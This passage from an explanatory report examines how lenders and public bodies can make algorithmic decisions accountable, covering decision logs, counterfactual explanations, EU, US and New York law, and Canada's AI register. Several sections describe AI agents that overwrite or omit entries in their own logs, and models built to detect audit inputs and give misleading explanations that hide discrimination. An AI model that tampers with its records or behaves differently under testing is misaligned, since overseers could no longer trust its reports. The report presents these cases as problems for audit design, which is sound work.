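Brandes also examined 25 real statements from a public EU database where online platforms report why they removed or restricted content. Eighteen gave no written explanation of why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The proportions are rough because 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day and a language model graded them, though Brandes checked the grades. They still suggest that a lender required to fill in a "human review" field might enter "reviewed" for thousands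 of decisions without describing the review.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems such as the lender's from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

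Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit systems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that it also does not specify which records would settle a given claim. In September 2026, international and European standards on logging were still awaiting final approval.

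Two other articles govern how long firms keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers, the firms that develop a system or have it developed. Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers deployers, the organisations that use one. The lender is both. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other institutions under EU financial governance rules keep the logs with the documents those rules require.

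Six months of log storage would be too short for this lender. Its network predicts whether a borrower will pay late during the first year, so the lender would delete the logs before it learned whether the predictions were right. The requirement to keep logs for a suitable period gives a regulator grounds to demand longer storage.

Even a complete log of the system may leave out how people used it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from weak oversight or confusion over who does what, and that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions do not capture these problems. In the specimen, only the entry for human action suggests that the officer's review was superficial. It records that the review took 44 seconds and that the officer did not open the letter.

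### What changes with language models and agents

Replaying a decision is harder if a language model wrote the assessment, because these models usually pick their words partly at random. The lender should store the text that the officer read, the full prompt, the model version and the settings that control the randomness. A reviewer can then run the model on the same application 50 times. If the original text left out a recent pay rise and 48 of the new texts mention it, the omission was a rare accident. If only five mention it, the model probably leaves out similar facts about other applicants.

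Staff can also change how the system behaves without changing the model. One new sentence in the prompt may make every assessment harsher. Changes to tools, the programs that a model can call to fetch data or take actions, can also affect the results. If a tool that looks up debts starts reporting them in pence instead of pounds, every applicant will appear to owe a hundred times as much. Zhao therefore wants records to identify the versions of the model, the tools, and controls such as approval steps.

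An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. A lending agent, for example, might fetch a credit file, read payslips, email an employer and then recommend refusing the loan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log the inputs, every use of a tool with its exact settings, the outputs and results, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The reasoning is the least reliable part of the log, because a model's written reasons may not match how it reached its answer. Even if a log misses only one step in 100 at random, about a quarter of 30-step tasks will have an incomplete record.

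Recording the options that software rejected can help answer audit questions. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested a record that lists the rules in force, the options available and why the software rejected some of them. This record was enough to answer all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log of the software's approvals and refusals was enough to answer two. Chernov chose the questions and designed the record, so the comparison shows what ordinary logs omit but not how well auditors would do in practice.

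An agent may also be able to alter its own log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends storing the log so that entries can be added but not changed, and letting only the program that runs the agent write to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

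One common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the chain unless every later entry is rewritten too, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest digest to reveal such a rewrite. But the chain protects only what is logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system of this kind, explicitly does not guarantee that every event will be recorded.

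Zhao shows why this gap matters with the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and its chain is intact, but it lists three emails with attachments where the mail server lists four. Someone who read only the agent's log could not tell that an email was missing. Zhao proves that no examination of the agent's own records can confirm such a claim if the agent could have left out an action that breaks the rule. A single unapproved email can still disprove the claim if the list of approvals is complete.

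The firm therefore needs a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries. A log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28, while a hash chain over the log kept by that software flagged none. Approvals also need a separate record. When an officer clicks "yes" in the agent's chat window, the lender should also have another system record what she approved, down to the recipient and the attached file.

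### Missing, altered and private records

The lender's staff may also tamper with records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems or managed them. Most of their organisations (87 per cent) kept records automatically, but 23 respondents said staff had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed records in bulk to meet performance targets and changed them back after the audit. The survey cannot show how common such fraud is, and most respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was for the better.

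A regulator can use Zhao's idea of a second record to look for decisions missing from the lender's records. If the lender requests a credit file for every applicant, the credit bureau has its own list of requests. If the bureau lists 10,000 requests and the lender can produce only 9,940 decision records, the regulator can ask about the other 60 applicants by name. The lender could also send the regulator a digest of each day's records so that the regulator can detect later changes.

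Complete records also create a risk, because they hold 400 facts about each of 10,000 people, many of whom never got a loan. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could harm people, and that police or surveillance agencies might want the records. The lender should encrypt the records, limit who can read them, and log each access. It should not delete the inputs early to avoid this risk, because nobody could then replay the decisions.

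Even complete and accurate records don't explain why the network produced its scores. A reviewer can establish that the applicant's score was 0.81 and that a higher income would have raised it, but not what the network learned about people like her. The records also cannot show which refused applicants would have repaid.

People who never applied leave no record. If branch staff tell customers from group B not to bother applying, the lender's files and the credit bureau's list will still match. To detect this, a regulator would have to send people from both groups into branches to ask about a loan, and compare what the staff tell them.

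## What can a refused applicant be told?

Error rates, audits and design documents mostly go to regulators, courts and researchers. The refused applicant usually gets a letter, and she may not care how the lender treats the other 9,999 people who apply each year. Her position supports an objection to relying on such disclosures:

1. A lender that refuses someone a loan owes her reasons that bear on her own case.
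2. Group statistics, design documents and audits do not supply such reasons.
3. Therefore, these disclosures cannot replace an explanation of the decision.

### What reasons are for

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the first premise by arguing that people need to know how an institution makes decisions about them in order to look after their own interests. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk reports a related argument that people who depend on an opaque system find it hard to plan their lives, because they may suffer setbacks that they could not foresee and do not know how to reverse.

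In both arguments, reasons matter because people can use them, so a critic can reply that other remedies may help more. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people with a complaint about an algorithm tend to want action, not an explanation. Suppose the lender's network wrongly refused three people. The first, whose income a clerk mistyped, needs someone to correct her data. The second, who missed three payments while she was in hospital, needs a loan officer to reconsider her case. The third has an accurate and ordinary file, but the network misjudged her. An officer who looked at her file afresh might give her a loan, whereas even a perfect account of the network's arithmetic might give her nothing to dispute.

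Compensation does not require a reason for each refusal either. If a regulator found that the network treated group B unfairly, it could order the lender to pay £200 to each of the 1,430 group B applicants it refused, or £286,000 in total. The regulator would not need to know which 700 of them would have repaid.

But the first two remedies work only if the applicant has some information about her case. She can't correct an income figure she has never seen, and she may not mention the hospital unless she knows that the missed payments counted against her. So the first premise still holds in a modest form: the lender owes her enough information to use the available remedies. Some people also think the lender owes her reasons as a matter of respect, whether or not she can use them, and better remedies don't address that claim.

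The second premise is largely true. If the network is wrong about 35 per cent of group B, an applicant from that group does not know whether it was wrong about her. A design document occasionally helps, as when a borrower who once agreed to postpone payments learns that the training data labelled people like her as late payers. The premise also leaves out disclosures about individual cases, such as a decision record that shows the applicant's inputs, her score and the threshold. The objection therefore succeeds against a lender that publishes only statistics and general documents, but a lender can tell an applicant a good deal about her own case without explaining the network.

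### The smallest change that would have led to a loan

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations give such statements to people affected by automated decisions. Despite its name, a counterfactual explanation gives one fact about the network's behaviour, not an explanation of how the network works. The lender can find that fact by running the network on altered applications.

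Take the applicant whose record gave a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.85. The lender could proceed as follows:

1. Start with the 400 inputs in her record.
2. Change one or more of them, run the network and note the new score.
3. Keep every altered version that reaches 0.85.
4. Report the version closest to the original.

To decide which version is closest, the lender needs a common scale for pounds, years and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then add up the results. Suppose the search finds four changes, each of which would have led to a loan on its own.

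| Change | Typical variation | Distance | Could she make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from 23 to 29 | 10 years | 0.6 | Only by waiting six years |
| Loan from £5,000 to £3,500 | £2,000 | 0.75 | Yes, if a smaller loan is any use to her |
| Income from £12,000 to £17,200 | £6,500 | 0.8 | She already earns £21,000, because the recorded figure is wrong |
| Missed payments from 3 to 1 | 1 | 2.0 | No, although old ones may eventually leave her credit file |

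Trying 20 values for each of the 400 inputs takes 8,000 queries. Trying every pair of inputs takes about 32 million, or less than an hour at 10,000 queries a second. Larger combinations need a more efficient search. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered application that minimises

λ × (score − 0.85)² + distance

where λ (lambda) sets how much reaching the threshold matters compared with staying close to the original. If λ is 100, leaving the application unchanged costs only 100 × 0.04², or 0.16, so the search has no reason to make a change that costs 0.75. If λ is 1,000, leaving it unchanged costs 1.6, and it becomes worthwhile to reduce the loan. The program raises λ until the best version is close enough to the threshold.

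Anyone with black-box access can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application and seeing whether the network approves it, which is a great advantage over the input scores that SHAP and LIME produce. A counterfactual does not depend on a simplified model of the network. It also does not reveal the weights, so a lender has little reason to call it a trade secret. An applicant who uses it to become more creditworthy, or to avoid an unjustified refusal, is not gaming the system by Cofone and Strandburg's definition.

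### Choosing among true answers

All four rows of the table are true, but they would lead the applicant to do different things. If the letter says that an income of £17,200 would have been enough, she will see at once that the lender has the wrong figure. If it says that she should have asked for £3,500, she may accept a smaller loan and never discover the clerk's mistake.

The ranking also depends on the lender's choices. The closest change in the table is to be six years older, which is useless as advice. The lender can hold age fixed in the search, but someone has to decide which other inputs to hold fixed. The lender also chooses the scale for each input. If it took £10,000 as the typical variation in income, the income change would have a distance of 0.52 and move to first place.

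Even a change that the applicant can make may not work, because the search kept the other 399 inputs fixed, and changing one fact about her life can alter some of them. If she finds a job that pays £5,200 more, the number of months in her current job falls to zero, and the network may refuse her again.

The advice may also be out of date by the time she has followed it. Suppose she spends a year raising her income to exactly the figure in the letter, and the lender retrains its network meanwhile. Because the letter described the smallest sufficient change, her score would be right at the threshold. If retraining moves scores near the threshold up or down at random, about half of the people who followed the lender's advice will fall short. The lender could look for changes that reach a score of 0.88 instead of 0.85, or promise to honour its advice for a year.

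The most serious weakness is that a firm can pick the answer that suits it. Suppose the applicant would also have got the loan if she had lived in a district where most people belong to group A. The lender can leave this out and tell her only about the smaller loan without writing anything false. Pamuk notes that most methods produce only a few counterfactuals, and that some of the best produce just one, so whoever runs the search decides which options the applicant hears about. A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the scale and the excluded inputs in advance and requiring the lender to give the applicant several answers and a copy of her data.

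Pamuk's more general objection is about power. Someone who receives a counterfactual can follow it or ignore it, but she can't examine the reasoning behind it. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as move house or have mental health treatment. Parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The objection is weaker against a lender whose applicants can borrow elsewhere, but much of its force returns if most lenders buy the same network. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public by standards that citizens have set through politics. That might improve the lending rule, but it would not tell this applicant that the lender has her income wrong.

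### Explanations that hide discrimination

A lender can also build a system that produces misleading explanations. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by exploiting the way LIME and SHAP work. Both methods run a model on many artificial cases, made by altering or mixing real ones. Some of these cases look odd, such as an applicant with a city-centre address and a village rent, and a dishonest lender can train a second program to recognise them. The system then decides real applications by postcode but applies a harmless rule based on savings to the artificial ones. Because the explanation is based mostly on results from the harmless rule, it gives savings as the reason for the decision.

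Slack and colleagues built such systems using COMPAS data and German credit data. Their models discriminated by race or gender on real cases, but the explanations often ranked an irrelevant input as the most important. Like Volkswagen's emissions software, the models behaved differently when they were being tested.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a firm can manipulate counterfactuals too, even though they look safer because anyone can check them. They trained models for which an ordinary search found that two groups of applicants needed similar changes to be approved. When they altered the starting application very slightly, the same search found a much easier change for the favoured group, up to 20 times smaller. A firm could make this alteration only for people it wanted to help. Each person would receive a true statement, and an auditor who ran the ordinary search would see no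 difference between the groups.

The researchers built their models to deceive, so these experiments show that such deception is possible, not that lenders practise it. An examiner with the lender's code might find the second program, and one with outcome statistics could see that the lender refuses far more people in one group. An applicant cannot discover either kind of deception from her letter, so an explanation is a poor substitute for an audit when checking for discrimination.

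### What the law requires

Lawmakers and courts have asked for different things, and a non-explainable network could meet some of their demands more easily than others.

| Rule | Required information | Could a non-explainable network comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The data used, and the procedure and principles applied to them, in plain terms | Probably, if the court accepts counterfactuals |
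| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes for the role; unclear for the main elements |
| US rules on refusing credit | The specific and accurate principal reasons | Only if the lender can identify those reasons reliably |
| *State v. Loomis*, on sentencing in Wisconsin | Written warnings to the judge about the score's limits | Yes |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

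The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer, known in the case as CK, asked for it.

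According to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to, although the firm had told CK nothing more. She sued again, and the Austrian judges asked the CJEU what the firm had to disclose. An expert they had appointed wanted it to hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year.

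The CJEU held in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. It must let the person understand which of her data the firm used. The firm must give this explanation even if the operations are complex.

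The lender could meet much of this standard without being able to explain its network. The CJEU added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual provides this, and the lender can produce one just by querying the network. Full compliance is less certain, because the judges also wrote that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it, and nobody can state the principles that the network learned. If a national court decided that counterfactuals were not enough, the lender could not use the network's complexity as a defence.

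Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more. The CJEU ruled that a firm must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. It found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because the law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The lender would therefore not have to send its weights to an applicant, but it might have to give them to a judge. The judge could not tell from the weights why the network refused the applicant, but an expert could use them to rerun her application and check the counterfactual in her letter.

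The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a loan officer confirms the lender's refusals. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU treated a score itself as an automated decision when another firm relied heavily on it. It is less clear how this applies to a lender that calculates its own scores. An officer who spends 44 seconds on a file probably adds little to the network's decision, but if the officer reads everything and sometimes disagrees, the refusal may fall outside this part of the GDPR.

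### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 may help when a person actually makes the decision. It covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

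The lender can easily describe the network's role. The network produced a score of 0.81, the credit policy required 0.85, and an officer confirmed the refusal. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to define. The lender can state the score, the threshold and the officer's grounds, but if the main elements include the facts that produced the score, it again has to rely on SHAP scores or counterfactuals.

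In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues for a broad reading of the right to explanation. It wants firms to explain how they used a person's information to reach the specific outcome, which the lender could do only in part. It also argues that the explanation should reveal possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or poor validation. Design documents and test results could supply that information. This is a lobbying position, not the law, and BEUC calls for official guidelines to settle such questions. It also notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR comes first when both would cover a case.

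It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 for Article 86, but postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the provision that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86 until then. The amended Act also exempts private firms' older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly after the rules start. A lender that puts its network into service before December 2027 and never changes the design might therefore avoid the duty altogether.

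### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, long before neural networks were common in lending, US law has required lenders that refuse credit to tell the applicant why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, require them to do so in an adverse-action notice. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), the notice must give every principal reason, and the reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to say how each factor affected the result. The official comments suggest that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

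The comments also describe ways to find the reasons, such as picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. This is simple for a scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor. The lender's network does not, so the lender would have to use a method such as SHAP, whose rankings are unstable.

A counterfactual does not solve this problem, because the smallest change that would have led to approval need not involve a principal reason for the refusal. The missed payments may have lowered the applicant's score far more than the size of her loan did, even though a smaller loan would have been the easiest way to reach the threshold. A notice that mentioned only the loan would then omit the missed payments.

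The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. O'Shaughnessy quotes its main point, that a lender cannot excuse a breach because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The Bureau warned in a footnote that reasons taken from a model that only approximates the real one might not be accurate enough.

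The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the use of sample forms in adverse-action notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The Bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it should not rely on the documents while it reviewed them, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

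Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawn circular only interpreted that duty and the Act and Regulation B remain in force. Consumer lawyers at NCLC (2025) advise colleagues that they can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits, and a court might reach the same conclusion from the regulation itself. A lender with a non-explainable network runs less risk of action by the Bureau than it did in 2023, but it can comply only if it can reliably identify the principal reasons. O'Shaughnessy reports that some analysts think many after-the-fact methods are good enough, and that the rules may still lead lenders to prefer more interpretable models.

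### Warnings in place of reasons

*State v. Loomis* (2016) required much less of an opaque system. After Wisconsin prosecutors connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting, he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A judge who had seen his COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation, and that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case, whereas COMPAS drew on how groups of other people had behaved.

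The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It relied partly on the fact that Loomis could check the answers and records behind his scores, and partly on the other grounds that the judge had given for the sentence. For future cases, it required any report containing COMPAS scores to warn the judge that:

- the developer treats the calculation as a trade secret;
- the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
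- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population, and its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it.

The court also said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give independent reasons for the sentence.

A non-explainable network could easily meet this standard if a warning were added that nobody can explain its scores. But the warnings don't give the defendant any reasons specific to his case. They advise caution but don't specify how much the judge should discount a score of 8. Even the warning about minorities omits the size of the gap that ProPublica measured. The real protection in *Loomis* is the judge's duty to justify the sentence on other grounds. If a lender's officers had to justify refusals on grounds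 other than the score, each refused applicant would get reasons from a person. But an officer who had already seen a low score might just look for grounds to support it.

### Do such notices help people contest decisions?

By making lenders give reasons for refusing credit, the US Congress wanted to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination. O'Shaughnessy cites an officer at one lender who thinks the requirement has discouraged discrimination, because developers choosing inputs have to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world about them. Other analysts think the notices lenders send are rarely clear or practical enough to help consumers much.

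Experiments have mostly measured how fair a decision seems to people, not whether they manage to overturn a bad one. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people about fictional decisions on matters such as loans and insurance, explained in several styles, including one that described what change would have altered the outcome. No style was clearly best. The style affected how fair the decisions seemed mainly when people could compare several, which refused applicants normally can't do because they get only one letter.

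Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge a loan decision, varying whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The result suggests that a letter giving reasons does not replace an appeal process. Neither experiment shows that people given an explanation find more mistakes, and a misleading explanation could also make a decision seem fair.

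CK's case provides a little real-world evidence. The information she received was misleading, and more than five years after winning in an Austrian court, she was still trying to get an explanation.

The lender could test its own letters. It refuses 3,068 people a year, and could send a random half of them a list of the main reasons and the other half the same list with a copy of their data and three counterfactuals. If the fuller letter raised the share of people who got a refusal overturned from 2 to 4 per cent, the trial would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Loan officers who review the challenges should not know which letter each person received, since they might treat the two halves differently.

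## Do laws that require disclosure produce useful information?

Firms may prefer not to publish error rates, admit auditors or keep decision records, so some governments have made disclosure compulsory. Researchers have studied the results mainly for hiring software and for programs that public bodies use, and the disclosures they found often contained too little information for an outsider to judge the system.

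### Who needs which information

Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the general public as the gold standard, because the public is the party that decision-makers are supposed to serve. But the public includes competitors and people who might game the system, and few people can interpret computer code. They suggest giving more detailed information to smaller audiences. For the invented lender, the division might look like this:

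| Audience | What it could receive | What it could do with it | What would help it little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, including journalists | Approval and error rates for each group | Compare lenders and press for changes | The network's code |
| A regulator | Design documents, detailed error tables, decision records | Compare 50 lenders and order repairs | One applicant's counterfactual |
| A hired auditor | Permission to query the network, and perhaps its weights | Measure the parity gap and search for failures | A general statement of the lender's aims |
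| A court, under a protective order | One applicant's record and the network that judged her | Have an expert rerun her application | The average error rate |
| Researchers | Thousands of decisions with outcomes, but without names | Look for faults that nobody had thought to ask about | A summary written by the lender |

A lender's error profile is more useful to a journalist than to an applicant. The record of the decision on her own application is more useful to the applicant, because it might show that a clerk mistyped her income. A regulator who read only that record could not tell how often clerks make such mistakes.

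A protective order lets the other side's lawyers and experts see secret material during a lawsuit but keeps it from journalists and the public. This may be enough for the applicant who sues, but the other 1,429 people in group B whom the lender refused would learn nothing unless the judge, after seeing the material, decided to make more of it public. Researchers may instead face what Cofone and Strandburg call a "walled garden", which admits only qualified people and lets them run only certain kinds of test.

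Whoever receives the information also needs to understand both the software and the decisions it makes. A statistician could check the lender's accuracy figures without realising that an agreed postponement is not a late payment. A credit expert would know that, but might not notice that staff had tested the network only on old loans. Cofone and Strandburg think this need for two kinds of expertise is a new problem, whereas regulators have long dealt with auditors and agencies that have interests of their own.

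### Asking public bodies for their records

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and every state has a similar law. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) tested what such requests reveal about predictive algorithms by filing 42 of them in 23 states, about six programs used by state and local governments. They wanted to know what policy judgements each program contained, how well it worked and whether it was fair, but in almost every case the replies did not include enough information to determine this.

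A records law gives people a right to existing records but does not make officials write new ones, so it cannot supply information the agency never had. Outsiders can usually assess a program without its code, but they need to know what the agency wanted the program to achieve, how the developer built it, and whether anyone had checked that it worked. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that governments must start creating records of their objectives and tests, and that contractors must tell the agency how they developed the program. Some agencies and vendors also claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but Brauneis and Goodman did not consider trade secrets the main obstacle.

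The sample was small, but the researchers had picked the most widely used and well-reviewed programs, including some from non-profit organisations and universities. One would expect these programs to have better records than most.

Contracting out makes the gaps larger. The federal law covers only records that an agency "controls", and courts have often read this to exclude software that the agency merely licenses. In a study that Bloch-Wehba cites, nearly half of 157 uses of AI by federal agencies involved commercial suppliers or partnerships with private firms. The problem existed before agencies used AI. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests about the disaster, but nobody could use the law to obtain the records of United Space Alliance, the contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle.

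Requests work better when the agency itself holds what people want. ProPublica, for example, could measure COMPAS's errors because a Florida county released the scores. Bloch-Wehba also mentions a successful request for a computer model the Environmental Protection Agency used to set policy on greenhouse gases.

### What a New York bias audit measures

Records laws do not cover private employers, so New York City passed a separate law for them in 2021. Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates.

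The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The lender approves 79 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B, so group B's ratio would be 0.44.

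Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.44 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit also omits error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the software rejects people who would have done the job well.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

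Missing data can hide a gap too. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. But suppose it also selected 20 of another 60 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 20 were all men and the other 40 all women, the true ratio would be 0.55. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once applicants of unknown sex or race were included.

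New York's audits cover only sex and race, so they do not measure age bias. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

### How many employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent).

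The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a person. Two firms using identical software can therefore have different duties. If the lender used its network to hire staff, and a manager called the score "one consideration among several", the lender could decide that it was not covered. It would not have to tell anyone about this decision or explain it.

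If the students found no audit for an employer, the employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, may have kept its audit private, or may have posted it somewhere the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the firms that comply but not the firms that break the law.

The audits that the students did find looked good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's collection were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Suppose 100 employers commissioned audits, and 60 got good results and 40 got bad ones. If 50 of the 60 and 2 of the 40 published their audits, 96 per cent of the published audits would be good.

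Employers have a financial reason not to publish. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer thought it had a 1 per cent chance of paying that, the expected fine would be about $5,500, far less than the cost of a lawsuit.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software makes decisions that the law would cover. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers also put each new audit at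 the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. A job seeker with only a few hours to search would have little chance of comparing employers or finding out whether one had improved.

### Enforcement in New York

The Department relied on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work, because a rejected candidate rarely knows whether software ranked her, let alone how much weight the employer gave the ranking. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

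In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings on the first two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff repeated the review and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

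These figures suggest that posting more audits would not solve the problem by itself, since up to half of those already posted may have been defective. Enforcement may now be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the Department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. That advice concerns the Department's work in general, so it does not show that hiring software will be a priority.

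### Government registers

A public register avoids two of New York's problems, because all the disclosures are in one place and nobody has to ask for them. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Each entry gives details such as the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and stage of development.

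About 86 per cent of the systems in the register are for government employees, and many do office work such as searching, summarising or translating. But some influence decisions about people. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Across the register, 24.4 per cent of entries do not list the data the system uses, and few describe how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise mistakes.

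Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, but found nothing under that name. The department may have left it out or described it in other words, and an applicant who had heard of Chinook could not tell which.

A separate Canadian rule requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a study that found published assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. A citizen who found one of these tools would therefore usually find no published assessment. The rule may not have covered all 303, so the tools without assessments did not necessarily break it.

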